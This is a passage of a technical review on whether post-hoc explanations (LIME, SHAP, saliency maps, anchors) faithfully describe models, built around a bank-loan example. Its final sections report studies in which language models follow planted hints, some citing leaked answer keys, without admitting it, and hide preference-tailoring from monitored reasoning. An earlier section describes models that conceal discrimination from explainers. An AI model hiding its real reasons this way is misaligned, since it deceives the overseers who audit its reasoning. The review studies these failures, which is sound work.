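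Finding the largest possible box is much harder. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of model runs grows with the number of ways to choose half of the features. They call the problem infeasible for 10 to 30 features. The bound supports this at 30 features, where there are about 155 million ways, but not at 10, where there are only 252.

A box can also reveal a false explanation. In another experiment, the surrogate gave zero weight to a feature that was important in the data. The box was usually long in that feature's direction when the model did not use the feature, and much shorter when it did. The experiment included only inputs where the feature could make a clear difference, so it does not show how often the check would work for an arbitrary applicant.

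### Whether people with the same reason get the same decision

Two people can be far apart in most features and still share a stated reason. Dasgupta and colleagues define two tests for this situation. Let f(x) be the decision for person x, e(x) the explanation x receives, and x′ someone drawn at random from the population:

consistency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′ )

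Consistency compares people who received the same explanation, while sufficiency compares everyone the explanation fits, whatever reason the bank gave them. Averaging either score over all people gives a score for the explanation method.

Suppose a bank approves anyone with a guarantor, and otherwise refuses people who have a low income or heavy debts. It decides ten applications as follows:

| Applicant | Income | Debts | Guarantor | Decision | Stated reason |
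|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Light | No | Refused | Low income |
| 2 | Low | Light | No | Refused | Low income |
| 3 | Low | Heavy | No | Refused | Low income |
| 4 | Low | Heavy | No | Refused | Heavy debts |
| 5 | Good | Heavy | No | Refused | Heavy debts |
| 6 | Good | Heavy | No | Refused | Heavy debts |
| 7 | Low | Light | Yes | Approved | Guarantor |
| 8 | Low | Light | Yes | Approved | Guarantor |
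| 9 | Good | Light | No | Approved | Good income and light debts |
| 10 | Good | Light | No | Approved | Good income and light debts |

Consistency is perfect, because everyone with the same stated reason got the same decision. But the sufficiency of "low income" is only 67%, because the bank refused four of the six applicants with low incomes. The other reasons score 100%, so the average over all ten people is 90%. A loan officer who saw only the letters to applicants 1, 2 and 3 would wrongly expect the bank to refuse applicants 7 and 8. The reason "low income and no guarantor" would fit applicants 1 to 4, all of whom the bank refused.

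In theory, SHAP has perfect consistency, because completeness means that two people with identical attributions must have the same output. In practice, almost no two people have identical attributions. Dasgupta and colleagues tested SHAP on the Adult dataset, which contains census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They estimated SHAP's consistency at 0.02, because their method counts an explanation that only one person receives as zero. The estimate rose to 0.95 when they rounded the attributions to one decimal place, and was 0.15 when they kept only the ranking of the features. The low scores may reflect a lack of repeated explanations more than real inconsistency.

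The number of people needed for a reliable estimate grows with the number of possible explanations. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as its own explanation, both true scores were 1, but the estimates did not reach 0.9 until the sample contained 4,300 people. If every explanation is different, there may be no finite sample large enough. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can give the same explanations on every sample even though one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5.

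*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyzes whether applicants or an auditor can check a bank's explanations by pooling them with its decisions and looking for contradictions. The number of decisions and explanations they need depends on how local the explanations are, and it can be very large when there are many features. If no two applicants fall within the region covered by the same explanation, their explanations cannot contradict each other, even if the bank made up the reasons.

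### Anchors and how much they cover

Anchors are if-then rules with a stated precision and coverage, so anyone can check whether an anchor applies to another person. When an anchor's precision is measured on real people, it equals the anchor's sufficiency.

On the Adult data, Dasgupta and colleagues compared two anchors for a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing and whom the model predicted to earn no more than $50,000. The looser anchor applied to 7,438 people in the test data, and the model gave 95% of them the same prediction as the man. The stricter anchor raised this to 98% but applied to only 1,690 people. One of its conditions was a limit on the record's census weight, the number of people the record represents. The model may use that weight, but it would mean little to the man.

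Coverage can be much lower for text. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *REX*, explained two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative and one that detects abnormal heartbeats. For each input they made 10,000 altered copies and counted how many satisfied the anchor. The anchors were right for 91–99% of the copies they covered, but they covered only about 5% of an input's copies, which is not the same as coverage of the whole dataset. The copies also varied in length, which puts anchors at a disadvantage because the original method makes copies of a fixed length.

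In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, a network rates "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. The anchor for both is that the sentence contains "never" and "fails". Each rule may be precise among copies of its own sentence, but the two are inconsistent because they give the same condition for opposite predictions. Liu and Zhang add conditions about word order, such as "never" coming directly before "fails". This raised coverage to 12–14% for the two review networks and slightly improved precision.

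They then asked 19 computer science students to use the explanations to predict one network's output for new sentences, with the option of answering that they didn't know. About 48% of their predictions were correct with ordinary anchors, compared with 87% when the anchors included word order. In about a quarter of all answers, students applied an ordinary anchor to a sentence of a different length, which was outside its scope. The test favoured the authors' version because the new sentences came from their own method of making copies. It still shows that readers may apply a rule too broadly, even when its conditions are explicit.

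### Whether a few local models can describe the whole

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, found that a few local explanations were often enough to describe a whole model. They used 12 datasets and several explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad. For each model, they generated about 500 local surrogates and calculated every surrogate's error on every case. They then built a small set by repeatedly adding the surrogate that improved it most. This method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible improvement, and in their tests it came close to the best possible.

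With about five surrogates, the error on new cases was close to that of the full set, and sometimes lower. Adding more surrogates made little difference. On artificial data with four clusters, each following its own linear rule, the method found four surrogates close to the true rules. It also reduced 500 explanations of a particle-physics model to four that agreed with known theory, for example that wider sprays of particles are more likely to come from gluons than from quarks.

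Many of the local explanations in these datasets were redundant, which is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that each case needs its own explanation. Han and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that every linear explanation fails somewhere.

Matching the 500 surrogates doesn't show that the five describe the model well, since the 500 may describe it badly themselves. To choose which of the five applies to a new applicant, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the most similar person in the training data and use that person's surrogate. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from this lookup and not from the surrogates' formulas.

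Their measure of coverage doesn't require this choice, because it counts a case as covered if any surrogate in the set is close to the model's output. This is too lenient to count as evidence of understanding. Five surrogates that always output 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would cover every applicant, since one of them would always be within ten percentage points of the model's output, yet none of them uses any features.

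On the Adult data, a single linear model for everyone had a lower average error on new cases than the full sets of local surrogates, but its error was within the tolerance for only about 60% of the training cases. An auditor who looked only at average error would choose the single model without noticing that it exceeded the tolerance for the other 40%.

### Worse fidelity for some groups

Explanations may also fit one group of people worse than others. If explanations match the model for 90% of applicants overall, they could match it for only 70% of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and 92% of everyone else. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, using data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending.

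For a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, the rate at which LIME's surrogates agreed with the network was 21.4 percentage points below average for one racial group. On the Adult data, the gap in agreement between men and women was 20.6 points. In the other two datasets, the group with the lowest agreement was less than one point below average. The minority group did not always have the lowest agreement.

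SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it used all the features. Completeness guarantees perfect fidelity of this kind for everyone, so the result does not show that SHAP divided the credit correctly for any group. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, as a bank would in a short letter, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

They also trained LIME's surrogates to concentrate on cases that an earlier version got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the datasets but not on the reoffending data.

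Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to test possible causes of differences in explanation fidelity between groups. The gap in LIME's fidelity was far larger when the relation between a feature and the outcome differed strongly between groups than when one group was underrepresented in the training data. In the first case, the gap reached 27.6 points for a neural network that did not receive group membership as an input, and 5.9 points for one that did. In the second, it was at most 1.6 points, even when one group made up only 5% of the training data.

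Giving the model each person's sex did not help on the Adult data. With equal numbers of men and women in the training data, the gap was 7.8 points for a neural network that received this information and 6.7 for one that did not. Collecting more data on a small group may therefore not improve the explanations for that group, and the bank would have to measure fidelity separately for each group to check whether it did.

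### When averaging attributions hides an effect

An auditor may also average the attributions in many letters to get one number for each feature. If the auditor keeps the signs, opposite effects cancel. Suppose loan length adds 10 points of risk for half the applicants and subtracts 10 points for the other half. The average is zero, although loan length affected every applicant.

With SHAP, this cancellation often follows from how the values are defined. If the features do not interact and the auditor averages over the same people who make up the background data, every feature's average SHAP value is exactly zero, however much the model uses that feature.

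Averaging the sizes of the attributions without their signs prevents this. The length of the loan then scores 10, but so would a feature that raised the risk by 10 points in every letter. Even the average size can miss a feature completely. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model with two features whose values lie on a ring. One feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the model depends on it. This happens because SHAP combines feature values from different points. Many of these combinations fall off the ring, where the model's outputs can cancel the feature's effect.

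A loan model can behave in the same way. Suppose half the applicants are retired and over 70, a quarter are under 70 with permanent jobs, and a quarter are under 70 with temporary jobs. The model gives these risks:

| | Under 70 | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 15% | 35% (no such applicants) |
| Temporary job | 25% | 5% (no such applicants) |
| Retired | 20% (no such applicants) | 20% |

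For an applicant under 70 with a permanent job, SHAP starts from the average risk of 20%. If it adds her job first, it averages the risks for permanent workers under 70 (15%) and those 70 or over (35%), so the risk rises by 5 points to 25%. If it adds her age first, the risk stays at 20%, and adding her job then lowers it by 5 points to 15%. The two changes from adding her job average zero. For people with temporary jobs, the signs are reversed and the average is also zero. For retired people, adding the job changes nothing in either order.

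The attribution for employment is therefore zero for every real applicant, even though a temporary job raises the risk of someone under 70 from 15% to 25%. The effect appears only in combinations that never occur. SHAP would give employment 10 points for a person over 70 with a permanent job, but an auditor who explains only real applications will not see this.

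## Tests in which the correct explanation is known

Nobody knows the true reasons for a real black box's decisions, such as the refusals made by a bank's network, so researchers cannot check LIME or SHAP explanations against them. They can instead test an explanation method on a model they already understand, randomize a network's weights and see whether its explanations change, or remove the features that an explanation calls important and see how the output changes. Each of these tests checks something narrower than whether the bank's letter gives the true reasons for a refusal.

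### Models whose workings are known

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, tested explanation methods on models whose output is a sum of separate parts. In the model x₁x₂ + x₃², for example, the value of each part is its exact contribution to the output. They compared the value of x₁x₂ with the total that a method gave to x₁ and x₂ together, without trying to divide that value between the two features.

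The test used two kinds of additive model fitted to real data, one made of smooth curves and the other of small neural networks. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explained and true contributions. The distance is 0 if the two sets of numbers are in the same proportions, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exactly opposite.

| Dataset | LIME, curves | SHAP, curves | LIME, networks | SHAP, networks |
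|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | – | – | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's near-perfect results are weaker evidence than they seem. Because of completeness and linearity, exact SHAP values for the features in one part of the model always sum to that part's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer added the average back before comparing, so exact SHAP values would score 0 on any model of this kind, however strongly its features interact. The benchmark tests whether the software calculates the values accurately, but not whether Shapley's way of dividing an interaction between two features describes the model well.

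LIME's results were poor partly because Carmichael and Scheirer converted each LIME coefficient into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's value. If LIME found the exact tangent to the model x² at x = 1, its coefficient would be 2, so this calculation would give a contribution of 2, although the true contribution is 1. Other failures are harder to attribute to this conversion. In the network for Boston house prices, LIME gave roughly the average contribution for the share of Black residents in a town and missed how the predicted price varied with it, while SHAP recovered the relationship closely.

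Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 formulas with different numbers of features and interactions. SHAP was again the most accurate of five methods, but errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME often failed to run and explained only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. The large formulas it could explain were the simpler ones, which is why its errors appeared to shrink as the number of features grew.

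The features in those formulas were independent, so those tests couldn't measure the effect of correlation. The real datasets contain correlated features, and SHAP's errors stayed small there. A version called SHAPR, which tries to allow for correlation, did worse, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on the Boston data, probably because it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. In the earlier example, the model outputs x₁, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95. When x₁ is absent, SHAPR replaces it with its expected value given x₂, which is 0.95x₂ if the features are normally distributed. For a person with both features at 1, x₁ then gets 0.525 and x₂ gets 0.475, although the model doesn't use x₂.

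Even for a known model, researchers have to decide what counts as the correct explanation. Some benchmarks use a linear model and take its weights as the answer. By that standard, exact SHAP values for the earlier model 3x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero, rank the features at (1, 6) in the wrong order. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object that this gives every applicant the same correct explanation. They add that the usual scores compare only the order and signs of the features, so an explanation gets the same score for a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with 0.5 and 0.3.

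Tests on models whose correct explanation is known are most useful for exposing bad explanation methods. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that success on these tests cannot prove that a method is faithful to every model. A large network may combine its features in ways unlike any additive formula.

### Scrambling the network's weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this check to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original.

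Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient's maps and those of GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network.

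In one example, an Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Someone looking at the picture could easily miss that the signs had been scrambled.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels but cannot learn any real relation between them and the images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, and a user could mistake this for a sensible explanation.

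Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise passes. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to zero. A program that printed random pixels would therefore get one of the best possible scores. The gradient's maps are noisy, and Binder and colleagues argue that this explains part of its success.

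They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so the lake should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It does not answer the criticism of Guided Backpropagation, though, because that method's maps stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the lower layers too.

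Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer a better defence. Many test images show nothing but the object, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The map can then look the same before and after training even if the method works properly. They designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. An accurate network has to use the relevant object, so they knew roughly what a correct map should mark. Guided Backpropagation marked the right object for each network, and its maps looked clearly different from those for a random network.

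Guided Backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But the tasks were simple, and Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be risky. On ordinary photographs, a user still cannot rely on the method to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation of the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which suggests no change, but an SSIM of only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading here because smooth maps with no negative values point in much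 the same direction. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have opposite rankings but a cosine similarity of 0.995.

### Removing the features that an explanation calls important

In a deletion test, researchers remove the features with the largest attributions, usually by setting them to zero, blurring them or replacing them with other values, and record how much the network's output changes. If the explanation is right, removing these features should change the output more than removing others.

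*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied such a test to networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the stop that the gradient marked as most important changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did almost equally well, with average rates within two percentage points of each other, although the three methods highlighted different things. A deletion score therefore cannot always show which of several conflicting explanations to believe. The paper also repeated the test with random weights. One type of network changed its decision only about 1.7 times as often when trained as when random, so part of its score came from the network's design rather than from what it had learned.

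Deletion also creates inputs unlike those in the training data. A grey square over the dog's head in a photograph hides information about the dog, but the network has never had to classify grey squares, so its output may change because the square is unfamiliar rather than because the information is missing. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to reduce the problem, but a blurred patch in a sharp photograph is also unusual.

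Sara Hooker and her co-authors proposed removing the supposedly important features from the training and test data, training a new network on what is left, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels greyed out, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that those pixels held useful information.

However, this then tests a different model. Suppose the bank uses the model "x₁" from the earlier example, where the target is the average of x₁ and x₂.

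| | Squared error |
|---|---|
| The bank's model | 0.025 |
| The same model with x₁ set to its average | 0.975 |
| The best linear model trained without x₁ | 0.024 |

Removing x₁ without retraining makes the predictions much worse, which correctly shows that the model depends on it. If the model is retrained without x₁, it uses x₂ instead and the error falls slightly, so x₁ appears not to matter. Both results are correct, because retraining measures whether the data contain a substitute for x₁, and the bank's model does not use that substitute.

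### AXE

Rawal and colleagues proposed AXE, a method that needs neither a correct explanation nor artificial inputs. It tests whether the features named in an explanation are enough to predict the model's output. If the explanation for an applicant names debts as the main reason, AXE finds the applicants whose debts are closest to hers and predicts that the model made the same decision for her as for most of them. It repeats this for every applicant, using the features in that person's own explanation, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

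Rawal and colleagues used models that hide discrimination to test measures that score explanations. They built ten such models from credit and crime data, using an attack devised by Dylan Slack and others. Each model decides by race or gender for real people but uses a harmless feature, the foil, for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so the explanation names the foil. The researchers checked whether each measure scored an explanation naming race or gender above one naming a foil.

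AXE succeeded for all ten. Another measure, which scores how much the output changes when the important feature changes, failed for three. A related measure, which scores how little the output changes when the unimportant features change, failed for seven. Both use altered inputs, so a model that behaves differently on such inputs can mislead both the explainer and these measures of it.

This is good evidence that AXE resists this attack, but the task suited it. Race or gender predicted the models' decisions with 96–100% accuracy, compared with only 68–77% for the foils. AXE would have difficulty distinguishing race from a foil that was closely correlated with it. In the earlier example where everyone with a low income lives in one district, it would give a perfect score to an explanation naming income even if the model used only the district. A high score is also easy to get when a model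 refuses nearly everyone, because the nearest neighbours will mostly be refusals whichever feature the explanation names.

### Metamorphic tests on Rashomon sets

When software engineers do not know a program's correct output, they can use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs. For example, adding a condition to a database search should never produce more results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) defines five such relations for explanations.

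Researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one on California house prices and one on red wine quality. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then changed individual features by a fixed amount. The table shows how often each relation failed.

| Relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
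|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the output more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
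| The effects of the top two features are in the same ratio as their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods usually identified a feature that mattered, but the size of a feature's attribution was a poor guide to the size of its effect. About three in ten features that looked irrelevant had a noticeable effect on the output or the explanation.

The third relation bears most directly on the Rashomon effect. When two good models had different top features, their sensitivities rarely differed in the way the explanations implied. If each of the two comparisons were a coin toss, the relation would fail 75% of the time, close to the observed rates. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set often come from the explainer, not the models. That may be true of these datasets, but the top features differed in only 3–12% of comparisons where the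 relation could be tested. LIME gave nearly all the wine models the same top feature, and the experiment cannot show whether that feature dominated in those models or LIME missed differences between them.

An explanation can fail a relation without being false, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, exact SHAP values for 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 6) would fail the first relation because they are not meant to measure the effect of small changes.

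### Whether the measures agree

These measures often rank the same methods differently. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient and Integrated Gradients on tests that randomised the network, but clearly better on tests that covered parts of the image. In Rawal and colleagues' experiment, the two measures based on altered features produced the same pass-or-fail result for only four of the ten models.

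SHAP did much better than LIME in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests of contributions, but in Spieker and colleagues' tests, LIME's rankings matched the models' sensitivities slightly better than SHAP's on both datasets. This would be expected if contributions and sensitivities differ, and it fits Han and colleagues' results.

Some disagreements about which explanation method is more accurate come only from how the error is measured. On Carmichael and Scheirer's formulas, LIME and another method, MAPLE, swapped ranks when the measure changed from cosine to Euclidean distance. If the true contributions are (1, 1), an explanation of (10, 10) has a cosine distance of zero because its proportions are right, but its Euclidean distance is large. An explanation of (1, 0) has a smaller Euclidean distance but gets the proportions wrong.

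A researcher with a new method can therefore often find a measure that favours it. The bank has less choice of measure because it makes a particular claim in its letter, and a high score on a test of something else does not support that claim.

### Recovering relationships in the data

Some studies generate data from a known formula and check whether explanations recover it. This compares the explanation with the formula, not with the model. A faithful explanation of the bank's model "x₁" would fail such a test, while one that split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ would pass.

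Many researchers need the data test because they use explanations to study the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that relied on SHAP or LIME in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. The figure was 16.1% in leading journals.

To test how safe this is, they simulated 81 datasets, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of curved effects and interactions. They trained the most accurate model they could find for each dataset, then measured how often the explanations gave the right direction for a feature's effect and how well the explanations ranked the features by importance.

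On average, the explanations did well, and SHAP did better than LIME, but results were much worse on some datasets. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between SHAP's ranking of features by importance and the correct ranking fell to about 0.5, and LIME's directions were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features contributed most to the poor results. It did little harm to SHAP's account of the model in Carmichael and Scheirer's real datasets, but correlated features make it harder to learn from the model how the data arose.

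Higher model accuracy improved SHAP's explanations but did not guarantee that they were correct. SHAP's score for direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 higher for each additional five percentage points of accuracy. In one dataset, the ten best models had accuracies within three percentage points of each other, yet SHAP ranked the same feature first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. Averaging the explanations over the ten models modestly improved SHAP's directions but did not remove the bad cases.

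The test of importance is also easier for SHAP to pass than it appears. Wang and colleagues applied SHAP to the true formula to get the correct ranking, then compared it with SHAP's ranking for the trained model. If SHAP hides an effect in both the formula and the model, as it hid the effect of employment in the earlier loan example, the two rankings agree and the test does not detect the error.

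Wang and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the explanations of equally accurate models as a warning sign. Across the datasets, agreement between models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with how well SHAP recovered the true order of importance, while agreement between their predictions had a correlation of only 0.09. Researchers can measure both kinds of agreement without knowing the true formula, but comparing explanations is a much better check.

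Agreement between models is still a check for one kind of error. In the simulations, the models had every feature in the formula, but models that lack some of those features can agree because they share the same error. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means.

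## Language models and models that keep changing

An explanation that is true when written may not stay true of the system people use. This can happen for three separate reasons, all of which apply to language models.

A language model's owner may change its weights. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested DeepSeek-R1 through an online service and got very different results from those other researchers had published for a model of the same name. Young suggests that an update to the model between the tests may partly explain the difference.

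A language model's behavior changes with its prompt, even when its weights are fixed. If a user adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, a model that would have chosen A may choose B.

Two wordings of the same question can also get different answers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Gemma-3-1B 20 questions that each combine two facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's country and that country's capital. The model answered correctly when asked about each of the 40 facts separately. It answered 11 of the combined questions correctly in each of two wordings but only nine in both, so whether it answered correctly depended on the wording for four of the 20.

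Mahale (2026) points out in *Explanation Multiplicity* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". A language model with fixed weights has a stable logic in the limited sense that the same text gives the same probabilities for the next word. People who rely on an explanation need more than that. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan files and says that the model refuses applicants with heavy debts. This describes a stable logic only if it holds after every update, whatever else the file contains, and however staff word their instructions. If only an update breaks the rule, the bank can put a date and a version on the explanation. If other text in the file breaks it, the explanation has to mention that text. If rewording the instructions breaks it, there may be no short rule about debts to state.

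### Explanations after an update

Caraker and colleagues simulated a long series of updates by retraining a model for 50 rounds on artificial data with highly correlated features, adding 5% noise to the data each time. The rank correlation between the current and original feature rankings fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. They advise against comparing rankings from distant updates without first testing how stable the rankings are.

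The advice is sensible, but the simulation is weak evidence about real updates. Added noise differs from another year of loan records, and features with a correlation of 0.9 can swap places in the ranking even after retraining on the same data. A bank could separate the effect of new data from the effect of retraining by training several models on the old data and several on the new. If the rankings vary as much among models trained on the same data as they do between the old and new models, the new data are probably not the cause.

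Advice on how to change a decision can fail after even a small update to the model. In the earlier toy model, an applicant with a very low income has a default risk of 10 + 35t per cent, where t is the debt load. If the bank approves risks of up to 24%, it can tell her to cut t from 1 to 0.4, which brings her to the limit. Suppose newer data then raise the weight of the interaction between income and debts from 20 to 25. Her risk at t = 0.4 is now 26%, and the bank refuses her again. If the bank had told her to cut t to 0.3, her risk would be 22% and she would get the loan.

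The advice that requires the smallest change from her brings her computed risk exactly to the limit, so any increase in that risk makes the advice fail. If updates raise and lower her risk equally often, such advice fails half the time. The bank can add a margin based on how far risks moved in past updates, but she then has to pay off more debt. It could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which doesn't require predicting how the model will change.

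Fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on a particular task, can also change how the model treats individual words. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,000 examples of positive and negative sentences, using five random seeds. They ranked the words in test sentences by attention, the weights the network uses to combine information from different words. The models' rankings were similar overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 14.5% of neighbouring pairs of words had an unstable order. Training three times as long gave the same percentage.

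With only five models, one model that differed from the others was enough to make a pair count as unstable, so false alarms are more likely than in the survey of 77 datasets. Caraker and colleagues also made ten copies of DistilBERT by adding random noise to its attention weights, which raised the figure to 88%. Adding noise does not ensure that the copies are accurate enough to belong to the Rashomon set, although Caraker and colleagues say that the copies represent the full set. They call the results preliminary, partly because attention weights are not SHAP values. Also, a word with a high attention weight may have little effect on the output.

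A high average correlation between rankings can hide changes among the most important words. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models to classify newsgroup posts. The models' SHAP rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.905, but the most important word was unstable for 60% of the posts.

### A model's account of its own reasons

A language model can also write its own explanation. If it does so after answering, the explanation is post-hoc, and the same network acts as both the model and the explainer. Many recent models instead write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. This text can influence the answer because the model processes it before producing the next words. But it does not show the calculations that produced it, so researchers have to check it against the model's behaviour like any other explanation.

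Researchers usually test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful by inserting a hint into the question. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. One check used the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

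| Hint | Answers that switched to it | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
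| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The rate for individual models, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. However, a model's ranking can depend heavily on the check used. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models by one check and first by the other. The keyword search accepts any reasoning that contains a phrase such as "the professor said", while Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint for its answer. Reasoning that mentions the professor but reaches the same answer on other grounds could pass the keyword search and fail Claude Sonnet 4's check.

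The 2025 experiment that Young extended found much lower rates of acknowledging hints, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. The model may have been updated between the two experiments, but Young also used more explicit hints and a broader standard for what counted as acknowledging them. Because these percentages depend on the kind of hint and the judge as well as the model, they are a poor guide to how often the same model's reasoning is faithful in ordinary use.

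Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. With the hint about an earlier conversation, there were only 650 switches in about 6,000 runs, or 11%. If 9% of answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, chance would account for more than a quarter of the 650. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would be correct.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so short replies that gave no reasons would produce the same gap.

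Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested models in a situation closer to how people use AI agents. They gave 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. For answers that matched the preference, they measured how often the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to it.

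For all 15 models, this intention appeared in the reasoning less often when the evidence came from a tool than when identically worded evidence came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate was also lower for raw material than for summaries. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages. An auditor who tests a model by putting hints in the user's message could therefore get too favourable a picture of its reasoning about retrieved documents.

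An answer can match the preference even if the preference had no effect. Depending on the condition, 43–58% of the answers matched, but each scenario appeared with two opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by keeping only cases in which the model did not commit to a side when it lacked the evidence.

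### What a missing mention shows

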